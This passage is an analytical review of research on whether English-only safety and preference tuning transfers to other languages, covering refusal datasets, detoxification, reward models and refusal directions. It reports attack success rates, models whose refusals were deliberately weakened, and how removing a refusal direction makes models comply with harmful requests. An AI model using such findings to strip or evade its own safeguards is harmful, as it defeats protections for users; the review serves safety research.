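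Toxicity in mGPT fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how similarly the model represents each language and English. They measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which tests whether the English sentence closest to a foreign one in the model's internal representations is its translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73 in mGPT and at between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

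A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Much of it may come from a contrast between two groups, since the seven Romance and Germanic languages cluster at the top. The four weakest languages are also the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and Li and colleagues think this is why their representations match English poorly. Czech did badly even though it uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same family as English. Russian has similarly rich inflection but was not among the weakest four, and mGPT was trained on more Russian text. This is slight evidence that the amount of text matters more than morphology, though two languages can't settle it.

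*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that methods that work in English routinely underperform in low-resource and morphologically rich languages. Li and colleagues cannot confirm or refute this for the hardest cases, because Perspective API covers only languages with a fair amount of text.

One later experiment looks like a failure of transfer but probably isn't. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, trained models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, with no toxic ones to reject. After English training, Aya-23's average toxicity score in seven languages rose slightly, from 22.96 to 23.76. But in English itself the score had fallen by less than 3 points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. DPO on thousands of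 pairs had changed the same model a great deal. (Their results for a sister model, Aya Expanse, need care. The text credits English training with a drop of 2.34 points, while the table gives that figure for Arabic training and shows a rise of 1.97 for English.)

### Refusals in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a comparable experiment on refusals. They built RefusEU, a dataset in which each item has a harmful request, a refusal as the preferred response and a compliant answer as the rejected one. It covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

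A normal chat model already refuses most harmful requests in English, which leaves tuning little to change. So the team started from copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), in which other developers had deliberately weakened refusal. The team tuned each with DPO on four mixes of languages and tested it on 1,400 new requests per language. They used two safety classifiers to judge the answers and GPT-4o mini to settle disagreements.

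| Training data | Pairs | 8B, average ASR | 70B, average ASR | 70B, Slovenian ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weakened model) | 0 | 59.38% | 67.93% | 73.29% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% | 19.80% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% | 11.14% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% | 4.17% |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% | 1.47% |

English-only tuning removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the 70B model, however, harmful answers remained much more common in some languages than in English (0.05%), mainly Slovenian (19.80%) and Slovak (13.54%).

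Balanced multilingual training was the best of the four mixes for the 70B model and the worst for the 8B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it gave the lowest rates in both, and NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, repeats this on the project's page, but their own per-language results contradict the claim for the 8B model.

### The same results under both transfer formulas

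The study reports rates before and after tuning, so it supplies everything the two formulas need. For the 70B model after English-only tuning, the transfer ratios of Slovenian and Lithuanian are

$$T_{\text{sl}} = \frac{73.29 - 19.80}{81.14 - 0.05} = \frac{53.49}{81.09} \approx 0.66, \qquad T_{\text{lt}} = \frac{50.43 - 8.21}{81.09} = \frac{42.22}{81.09} \approx 0.52.$$

The relative reductions are

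$$R_{\text{sl}} = \frac{53.49}{73.29} \approx 0.73, \qquad R_{\text{lt}} = \frac{42.22}{50.43} \approx 0.84.$$

Tuning carried over better to Slovenian by the transfer ratio, but better to Lithuanian by the relative reduction. Alignment leakage, the share of the English effect that was lost, was 34% for Slovenian and 48% for Lithuanian, even though there were more than twice as many harmful answers in Slovenian as in Lithuanian after tuning.

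| Language | ASR before | ASR after | Transfer ratio | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.14% | 0.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Polish | 88.93% | 2.12% | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 76.20% | 0.21% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 70.07% | 3.19% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Slovak | 72.14% | 13.54% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Slovenian | 73.29% | 19.80% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Latvian | 57.29% | 7.50% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| German | 49.80% | 1.40% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
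| Lithuanian | 50.43% | 8.21% | 0.52 | 0.84 |

German is closely related to English, and its rate of harmful answers fell to 1.40%, but its transfer ratio is lower than Slovenian's. The weakened model gave harmful answers to only half of the German requests, so the rate had less room to fall. The weakening may have worked less well in German, and in Lithuanian the model may also have failed to understand some requests. In either case, the relative reduction is a better guide to transfer than the transfer ratio.

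Czech and Slovak are the most informative pair in the table. Their speakers largely understand each other, and the two languages have very similar grammar and the same alphabet. Their rates of harmful answers were almost the same before English tuning, but afterward Slovak had four times as many harmful answers as Czech. Structural distance from English can hardly explain that difference. It might be explained by the larger amount of Czech text on the web. The Slovak requests may also have been harder, because language models wrote the requests separately for each language.

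### Answers in the wrong language

After English-only tuning, the 8B model had low rates of harmful output, but it also often stopped answering in the language of the request. The share of Slovak requests answered in Slovak fell from 73.8% to 23.4%. For German, Czech and Slovenian, the share roughly halved, to between 40% and 45%. The 70B model answered in the language of the request at least 99% of the time.

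Balanced training lowered the average share about as much as English-only tuning did, so English-only data isn't the only cause of the drop. The share for French fell from 97.9% to 22.3% even though the training data included French. But in the six languages with less text, English-only tuning lowered the share the most.

Switching languages may partly explain why the 8B model looks so safe. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained 11 copies of it on one language each, all with the same number of pairs, so these runs can be compared with the English one. The copy trained on French answered only 7.6% of Slovak requests in Slovak and had a Slovak ASR of 1.87%. The copies trained on Italian and Portuguese mostly kept answering in Slovak, and their ASRs were 25.32% and 23.71%. The Lithuanian and Latvian copies don't fit this pattern, since they rarely answered in Slovak and still did fairly badly.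 Overall, though, learning to switch to another language and refuse seems easier for a model than refusing in Slovak, but such a refusal is less useful to someone who reads only Slovak.

In the single-language runs, which used equal data, the copy trained on English also had the lowest average ASR of all 12. In 7 of the 11 other languages, it gave fewer harmful answers than the copy trained on that language. In Latvian, for example, ASR was 6.16% after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the copy still answered 35% of harmful requests.

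### Does English-only training fall short?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that tuning in English alone is insufficient for safety in other languages. If safety means a low rate of harmful answers in every language, the 70B model's results support this conclusion, because it gives harmful answers to a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian. It is much less clear whether this happens because the tuning left out other languages.

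The English-only mix had a twelfth as many pairs as the balanced one. All runs went through their data three times, so English-only training also made far fewer updates. If each processor handled its own pairs, as is usual, the settings imply about 180 updates for the English-only 70B model and about 2,170 for the balanced one. The English-only 8B model would have had about 360, because it ran on half as many processors. The extra updates could explain some of the difference between the two model sizes. There was no control run with 34,668 English pairs, the size of the balanced mix.

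Going from English to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and reduced the 70B model's Slovenian ASR from 19.80% to 11.14%, without any Slovenian examples. Adding the other six languages doubled the data again and reduced it to 1.47%. More data and data in the target language probably both help, but the design can't separate their effects. Each language mix also had only one run per model. In the mix without English, the 70B model's Polish ASR was 8.25%, higher than after English-only tuning, although that mix included Polish. With 1,400 test requests, the difference is too large to be sampling error, so single runs can evidently be off by several points.

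Meta had already trained Llama to refuse harmful requests, and the later weakening may not have erased all of that training. The English preference pairs may have reactivated refusals that the model had already learned in several languages. If so, transfer would look easier than it is for a model that has never learned to refuse.

Reactivation can't fully explain the 8B model's results. Meta's original 8B model gave harmful answers to 33.65% of the Slovenian requests, while the English-tuned copy did so for 2.09%. For the 70B model, the rate rose from 7.43% in the original to 19.80% in the copy.

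Every request in the RefusEU training data is harmful, and every preferred answer is a refusal. A model could therefore satisfy the DPO loss by refusing every request. The study didn't test refusals on harmless but sensitive requests, so its results don't show whether a model refuses only the harmful ones.

It does include 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, which another model graded from 1 to 5. In the six languages with less text, the weakened 8B model averaged 2.05 for doing the task correctly. It averaged 1.14 after English-only tuning, close to the minimum, and 1.71 after balanced training. Some values recur in places that suggest copying errors, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Even so, less harmful output in Latvian is a small achievement if the model also fails at nearly every ordinary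 task in that language. Its scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but a model can choose among given options without being able to write a useful answer.

An outside test raises the same suspicion. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports results for a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, whose languages include Thai, Bengali and Swahili. The model's average attack success rate outside English was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary Llama model it came from. The paper doesn't state which mix of languages the model was tuned on. This result could mean that the tuning transfers extremely well to distant languages or that the model refuses nearly everything.

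All 12 languages in the study are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. The Slavic and Baltic languages have rich inflection, so the study covers some of the typological distance between English and Finnish. It includes no agglutinative language, no language isolate and no language with as little available text as Khmer. The Czech and Slovak results show that extrapolating from structure is unsafe, so weak transfer to Slovenian is not good evidence that transfer to Basque would be even weaker.

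### Other training experiments

Transfer can also fail between typologically closer languages. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO to train small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety data in English, or in English and Italian together, and tested them in both languages. English-only training sometimes brought no improvement in Italian, and it made some models worse.

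Italian has plenty of text, shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, and did well in RefusEU, so distance is a poor explanation for these failures. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix them. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies, while putting safety instructions in the prompt generally worked. The more likely cause is the training method, or small models that react unpredictably to it. If tuning failed to transfer from English to Turkish, researchers would need a comparison of this kind before attributing the failure to Turkish.

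BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a smaller project, found that English-only tuning gave about 70% of the gain from tuning on translated prompts. On a jailbreak benchmark where higher is safer, the untuned model scored 0.570, the English-tuned model 0.754, and the model tuned on translated prompts 0.832. The best version, which also had translated reasoning steps, often beat the English-only one in English as well, so translated data may help partly by adding variety, not only by covering more languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) likewise found that training on high-resource languages alone did worse than a method that added others, but the remaining rate of harmful output was low, at 1.16% for one model on one benchmark.

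Refusal training can also work in languages absent from the training data when that data covers many languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained three models on requests in 44 languages, with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested them in 16 more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average ASR fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and to 2.1% in the new ones, which included Basque. Refusals of matching harmless requests, averaged over the non-English languages, rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Results were worse in Apertus, a Swiss open model, where the ASR in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

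This result shows that a model can refuse in a language without being trained on refusals in that language. But the tuning was not English-only, and many of the new languages had close relatives in the training set. It is still unclear how much of this transfer a single training language can achieve.

### Detoxification and refusal compared

Li and colleagues contrast their success with detoxification with the limited transfer that others had found for refusals. There are good reasons to expect this difference. Detoxification has to make toxic words less likely, whatever the prompt. A Turkish insult is offensive because of its words, and Li and colleagues found that the same internal units promote offensive words in several languages.

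To refuse a harmful request, a model has to work out what the person wants, recognise it as harmful and produce a different kind of answer. Someone who asks in Turkish how to forge a medical certificate may use no offensive words. Any of these steps can fail in a language the model handles poorly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, which should matter much more for refusing than for avoiding abusive output.

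The results so far don't show the expected difference. Relative reductions range from 0.59 to 0.92 in the detoxification study, while English-only refusal training averaged 0.96 in the 8B model and 0.92 in the 70B model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the detoxification study counts a single toxic continuation out of 25 as a failure and the two studies cover different languages.

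Krasnodębska and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having also run their 8B models on the RTP-LX prompts. English-only refusal training cut the rate of harmful output from 18.12% to 0.99%, a relative reduction of 0.95. That was the lowest rate among the four training mixes, compared with 2.23% for balanced training. So the same model, in the same 12 languages, improved about equally on both kinds of prompt. They did not report this test for the 70B model, which had shown weaker transfer.

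The makeup of the RefusEU data may explain why the difference did not appear. When every training pair favours a refusal, the model doesn't have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can learn to refuse almost as uniformly as it learns to avoid swear words. It is harder to refuse a request for a forged certificate while still helping someone who asks in Turkish how to get a real one. If detoxification does transfer more easily, the difference should appear in refusal selectivity after English-only tuning, which neither study measured.

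## English-only tuning for helpfulness

Helpfulness could transfer better or worse than refusal. A refusal is short and much the same in every language, while a good answer has to be well written in the user's language. But many qualities of a good answer, such as addressing the question or containing code that runs, hardly depend on language.

Researchers have tested three kinds of transfer, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

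- **Behaviour:** a model tuned on English pairs gives better answers in Turkish.
- **Judgement:** a reward model trained on English comparisons gives sensible scores to Turkish answers, so developers can use it to tune a model in Turkish.
- **Ranking:** the reward model puts two Turkish answers to the same request in the right order, even if its scores mean something different in Turkish than in English.

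English-only tuning is enough if behaviour transfers. If only judgement or ranking transfers, developers still have to train on Turkish answers, but they don't need Turkish speakers to compare them.

### Better answers after English pairs

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test of behaviour in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had instruction-tuned in 23 languages but never preference-tuned. They trained it with DPO on ranked answers to 50,000 English prompts. They also tried RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and a reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned models' answers with the original's on 200 prompts per language. Ties were possible, so the clearest measure is the share of wins minus the share of losses,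 which would be about zero if tuning had no effect.

| Method | English | Average of 22 other languages | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +18.5 points | +2.0 points | 0.11 |
| RLOO | +9.0 points | +7.3 points | 0.81 |

With 200 prompts, each English figure has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the RLOO ratio is close to meaningless. The evidence for weak transfer is stronger for DPO, because its ratio would be only about a third even if the true English gain were as low as 6 points.

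DPO transferred much better in another model. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on English pairs. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for judge models' tendency to favour long answers.

| Language | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
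| English | 9.02% | 17.24% | 1.00 |
| Russian | 3.96% | 11.05% | 0.86 |
| French | 4.73% | 11.56% | 0.83 |
| German | 3.71% | 10.17% | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 6.34% | 11.32% | 0.61 |

The two models' different starting points may explain the contrast. Llama's instruction tuning had been in English, and its answers were short before DPO nearly doubled their average length. Aya had already learned to follow instructions in all 23 languages, so it may have had less to gain from English pairs.

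Except for DPO on Aya, these ratios fall within the range of the 70B model's transfer ratios for refusal, so there is no good evidence that preferences about quality transfer better than refusals.

When Dang and colleagues spread the 50,000 prompts over five languages, the RLOO gain in the 18 languages outside the training data rose to 19.4 points. The way they built the pairs may be part of the reason. Each non-English pair compared an answer machine-translated from English with one that a stronger model had written directly in the language, and the translated answer lost 91% of the time. The model learned from those pairs to avoid stilted, translated-sounding text, which it can't learn from English pairs.

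### An English reward model in other languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in one of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese) and used each model to improve summaries in the other five. In one of their methods, best-of-n, the unchanged language model writes several summaries and the reward model picks one. Across the 30 combinations of two different languages, the picked summaries won 58.8% of comparisons with the original model's. Reward models trained on ratings machine-translated into the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%. Human judges checked some of the combinations and also generally preferred the improved summaries.

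A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may overrate certain Spanish words, which a model writing Spanish can exploit, while an English reward model's bias toward certain English words does no harm in Spanish. Their evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another.

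These reward models weren't very accurate. In a second task, dialogue, some were less accurate than a rule that chose answers by length. Evidently, even an inaccurate reward model can help improve a language model.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a stronger claim for English. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. On average, the English-trained models beat the target-language models in all four languages. The table shows the English-trained model's accuracy minus the target-language model's for Korean and Chinese, in percentage points.

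| Language and base model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Llama 3.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Korean, Qwen2.5 | +2.3 | −1.6 | +4.5 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Chinese, Llama 3.2 | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5 | −11.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +16.9 | +2.8 |

Most of the English-trained models' advantage comes from reasoning (mathematics and programming). Without that category, their lead in Korean shrinks to about 1.5 points, and in Chinese they fall 2 to 3 points behind. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model picked the better answer 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The target-language models learned from machine translations of the English data, so the experiment shows that original English data can work better than a machine translation of it. The experiment did not compare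 English data with preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

Accuracy on real votes is lower. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests English-trained reward models on posts from three online forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The models matched readers' preferences 57% to 68% of the time. Readers often disagree with one another, so language is probably not the only reason for the lower accuracy.

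### Implicit cross-lingual rewarding

A model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, because the shift $s_\theta(x,y)$ tends to be higher for the kinds of answer it learned to prefer. Yang and colleagues use the implicit reward from English tuning to label answers in other languages.

1. Translate 3,000 English requests into each target language.
2. Have the English-tuned model write ten answers to each translated request, for example in Swahili.
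3. Put each Swahili answer after the original English request, with an added instruction to reply in Swahili, and calculate how much tuning raised the answer's probability. Subtract a penalty for length.
4. Take the answers with the highest and lowest scores as the preferred and rejected answers to the Swahili request.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Then repeat from step 2 with the new model.

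The score in step 3 is

$$R(x,y) = \beta\, s_\theta\big(x_{\text{en}}, y\big) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English request with the added instruction, $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. The English request keeps the model closer to the conditions under which it learned its preferences. In Spanish, Russian, German and French, this score agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 65% of pairs. Using the translated request instead lowered agreement to 56%. Translating the answers into English lowered it to 47%, no better than guessing.

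Yang and colleagues also ran the method in three languages with less text. These are plain win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Language | After English DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.35% | 24.48% | 32.06% |
| Thai | 14.17% | 27.83% | 29.55% |
| Bengali | 4.35% | 10.23% | 14.09% |
| Swahili | 3.43% | 4.98% | 6.28% |

Thai gained over 15 points and Swahili fewer than 3. The method can only choose among answers the model writes, so if all ten Swahili answers are poor, choosing the best one doesn't help much. Longer answers may also account for part of the gains. In the main experiment, with the four European languages and English, the win rate rose by 12.72 points, but by only 5.97 after adjusting for length.

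### CroCo and the case for ranking

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a separate reward model, trained on English preferences but built on the multilingual model Qwen3. They translated 20,000 English instructions into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two models, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and an Aya model (3 billion), each generated 64 answers to every instruction in every language, and the reward model scored them all.

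The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score of the 64 answers and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. In earlier English experiments, this worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. The model then trains on its own answers with DPO.

The reward model doesn't need to use the same scale in every language. Suppose it scores an answer of quality $q$ in language $L$ as $R_L = a_L q + b_L$, with $a_L > 0$. In a language where $b_L$ is high, every answer gets a generous score. The best answer still comes out on top, and the distance that determines the rejected answer becomes

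$$\big|R_L - (\mu_L - 2\sigma_L)\big| = a_L\,\big|q - (\mu_q - 2\sigma_q)\big|,$$

so the method selects the same pair whatever $a_L$ and $b_L$ are. The DPO loss then uses the pair and ignores the scores. What would do damage is a reward model that puts Danish answers in the wrong order. (Uneven stretching of the scale could change which answer is rejected, but not which is preferred.)

The distinction matters because scores shift between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators, four of them reward models, score the same answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, and the reward models scored English lowest on average. One reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but with a single passing score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English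 answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It scored a bad answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked that answer below the better one in both languages.

A filter with one passing score for all languages would therefore let through more bad answers in Ukrainian. Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced such gaps in acceptance by 60.9% on average.

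Ranking accuracy varied between languages in Zhou and colleagues' results, though they describe it as uniformly high. On chat, one reward model was right 97% of the time in English and 56% in Hebrew, and another fell from 99% to 74%. CroCo's assumption can therefore fail too, even in a language with a fair amount of text.

It also mattered that scores were comparable across languages in one version of CroCo, because it trained on all the languages jointly and could pair a preferred answer in one language with a rejected answer in another. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found that average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between their seven languages, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each language. The difference between languages is small enough to ignore, but all seven are well-resourced European languages.

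### Where CroCo helped and where it didn't

On open-ended requests, the jointly trained models did better than their untuned versions. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, EuroLLM's win rate against its untuned version was between 53.8% and 58.4% in all seven languages, and the small Aya model's was between 55.5% and 66.3%. The gains were smaller with a second judge, Magistral. With that judge, the tuned Aya model did slightly worse than its untuned version in Danish (49.3%) and English (47.4%), and about the same in Italian. There were no human judges.

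EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh after separate training in each language. Irish and Welsh differ from English in putting the verb first, and Maltese is a Semitic language related to Arabic. However, tuning narrowed EuroLLM's gap with the larger Gemma 3 12B only in Galician and Maltese.

Scores improved much less on tests with fixed answers, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method, with changes ranging from −1.3 to +3.6 points. The paper's text reports that Aya improved in 11 of 14 combinations, but its table shows improvements in seven. No change in the table is larger than 0.6 points in either direction.

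Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared pairs made from English instructions with pairs made from translated ones. Averaged over the six other languages, English pairs raised EuroLLM's fixed-answer scores by 0.4 points and target-language pairs raised them by 0.9. The advantage of target-language pairs comes entirely from Italian, which has only three test sets and gave erratic results. Without Italian, the gains are 0.6 points for English pairs and 0.3 for target-language pairs. Both results are weak evidence about transfer, because tuning on English pairs lowered the English score by 0.4 points.

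The gains mostly disappeared when EuroLLM trained on Aya's answers. In a trial on Danish, they also disappeared when the model kept generating new answers during training, whereas Dang and colleagues found the opposite with RLOO. The algorithms differ and the Danish trial was small, so it is too early to say which approach transfers better.

All 14 languages in the CroCo study are European and use the Latin alphabet. None is Uralic or Turkic, and Basque isn't among them.

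### Right answers instead of preferred ones

Imperfect reward models complicate all of these results. If tuning fails in Swahili, either the model didn't learn or the reward model gave it inaccurate scores. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by training on puzzles whose answers a program can check.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, here eight, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. In the standard version, training raises or lowers the probability of the attempt according to

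$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

GRPO makes attempts that score above the group average more likely and the rest less likely. Adding a constant to all eight rewards doesn't change how they compare with the average, so GRPO, like DPO, needs no common scale across languages when each group contains only one language.

Dobler and colleagues trained nine small models separately in each of 11 languages and tested every resulting model in 14 languages. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new examples of the kinds of puzzle used in training.

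| Test language | Trained in English | Trained in the best other foreign language | Trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 25.6 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 27.5 |
| Thai | 22.6 | 24.2 (Spanish) | 28.6 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 32.2 |

English training brought large gains in all of these languages, but for each one, training in another foreign language worked better. English training achieved 85% of the gain from target-language training in French, 61% in Telugu and 54% in Swahili. On unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, all gains were smaller, and it was less clear that English training fell short of target-language training. For example, Swahili performance improved by 5.9 points after English training and 7.4 after Swahili training.

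Several models got much worse at hard mathematics after training in languages other than English, while English training mostly avoided this. Some Qwen3 models also got much worse at unfamiliar puzzles with English text after training in Swahili or Telugu. Each combination had only one run, so individual results could be flukes.

The rewards in this experiment are very different from human preferences. Only correct answers earned points. Each earned one point, plus up to half a point for following the required format and up to another half for reasoning in the required language. In the runs shown here, that language was English, and the models used it about 90% of the time. A model could therefore do well in Swahili by understanding the puzzle, solving it in English and giving the result. The reward does not depend on whether the model can write a clear or considerate paragraph in Swahili.

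### Politeness, register and local norms

It is also hard to measure with translated tests whether a paragraph is considerate. Dang and colleagues used a test set whose creators had avoided requests with cultural or geographic references. Wu and colleagues say that reusing reward models assumes a good English answer should still be good when translated into Spanish, but that this won't always hold for culture-specific requests.

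Politeness can be a problem even when the request has nothing to do with culture. Japanese and Korean mark respect and formality in verb endings, and English has no equivalent grammar. If someone asks for help with a message to a client's senior manager, an English preference pair can show that a clear message is better than a rambling one, but not which Korean verb ending to use. When the pair is translated into Korean, both answers may get the same ending, so a reward model can rank them correctly without distinguishing polite endings from rude ones. The translation may also get the politeness wrong. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating English into Japanese often produce text that is too casual or misuses honorifics.

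A test written in the target language can check for such errors directly. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) introduces a Japanese benchmark in which some wrong options mean the same as the right one but have the wrong level of formality. One part asks for an indirect refusal, and its wrong options include blunt refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. A model that learned to refuse from English preference pairs could pass a Japanese safety test but fail this part of the benchmark.

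Reward models may also miss local norms. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that scores on cultural questions often change with the language of the prompt. The reward model used in CroCo was most consistent in Chinese.

Better judge models may not be enough to solve the politeness problem, but part of it is easy to check. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, found that judge models confused two similar Korean speech levels, the everyday polite *haeyo* style and the formal *hapsyo* style. Adding a simple program that checks word endings raised agreement with human raters from 0.69 to 0.94. Running such a check before and after English-only tuning would show whether a model's Korean answers had become too casual or too formal, a change that an overall win rate can easily miss.

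## What a model shares between languages when it refuses

Tuning experiments compare a model's answers before and after training. They show how much refusal disappears in Slovenian or Swahili, but not what goes wrong inside the model. When a model explains in Amharic how to forge a medical certificate, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Both failures produce the same answer, but fixing the first means teaching the model what harmful requests look like in Amharic, while fixing the second only means getting it to use information it already has.

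### Harmfulness as a direction

Researchers look for the difference in a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while it processes a text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations $h(x)$ at the last token of each request $x$ in one chosen layer. They average each set and subtract one average from the other. Dividing by the length of the result gives the harmfulness direction $v$, and multiplying a request's activations by $v$ gives its harmfulness score $s$:

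$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v.$$

Here $\mu_H$ is the average for harmful requests and $\mu_N$ the average for harmless ones.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations for harmful English requests average $(5, 6)$ and those for harmless ones average $(2, 2)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The average harmful request scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.8$, and the average harmless one scores 2.8. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 5.3, halfway between the two scores.

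Suppose that in another language harmful requests average $(3, 3)$ and harmless ones average $(1, 0)$. Their scores are 4.2 and 0.6, both below 5.3, so the model answers both. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of request, because the harmful ones score much higher, but it doesn't refuse them. A threshold of 2.4 would separate them. If the two averages had coincided, no threshold would have done so.

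A refusal direction comes from the same subtraction, except that the harmful set contains only requests the model tends to refuse. The model tends to refuse most harmful requests in English, but the two directions can differ in a language where it seldom refuses.

### The universality claim

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English requests into 13 languages, from German to Yoruba, to create PolyRefuse, a dataset that several later studies build on. They then computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were nearly parallel at the layer where they affected refusal most.

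Parallel directions could be a mere correlation, so Wang and colleagues also changed the strength of the directions inside models. Weakening the refusal direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse. Directions from English, German and Thai each had these effects in other languages too. When the team strengthened any of the three in Gemma 2, compliance fell to zero in most languages. This is good evidence that a model uses much the same mechanism to refuse in Thai as in English.

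The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses. Wang and colleagues flag compliance above 10%, but they still used German, Chinese and Thai as sources of directions for Qwen2.5 7B, which complied with 13.5%, 14.9% and 21.0% of harmful requests in those languages. The clear exception is Yoruba, where the three main models complied with between 56.6% and 82.9% of requests. Yoruba also has by far the least text of the 14 languages. The claim is therefore least informative for languages like Yoruba, where transfer is most in doubt.

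Wang and colleagues argue that models comply with harmful requests in Yoruba, even though the refusal direction is shared, because they are worse at recognizing harm outside English, where harmful and harmless requests form less distinct clusters. They measure this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. English scored highest in all three models, but poor separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation. Yoruba scored higher than German in two of the models (0.32 against 0.22 in Llama 3.1), although Llama complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones.

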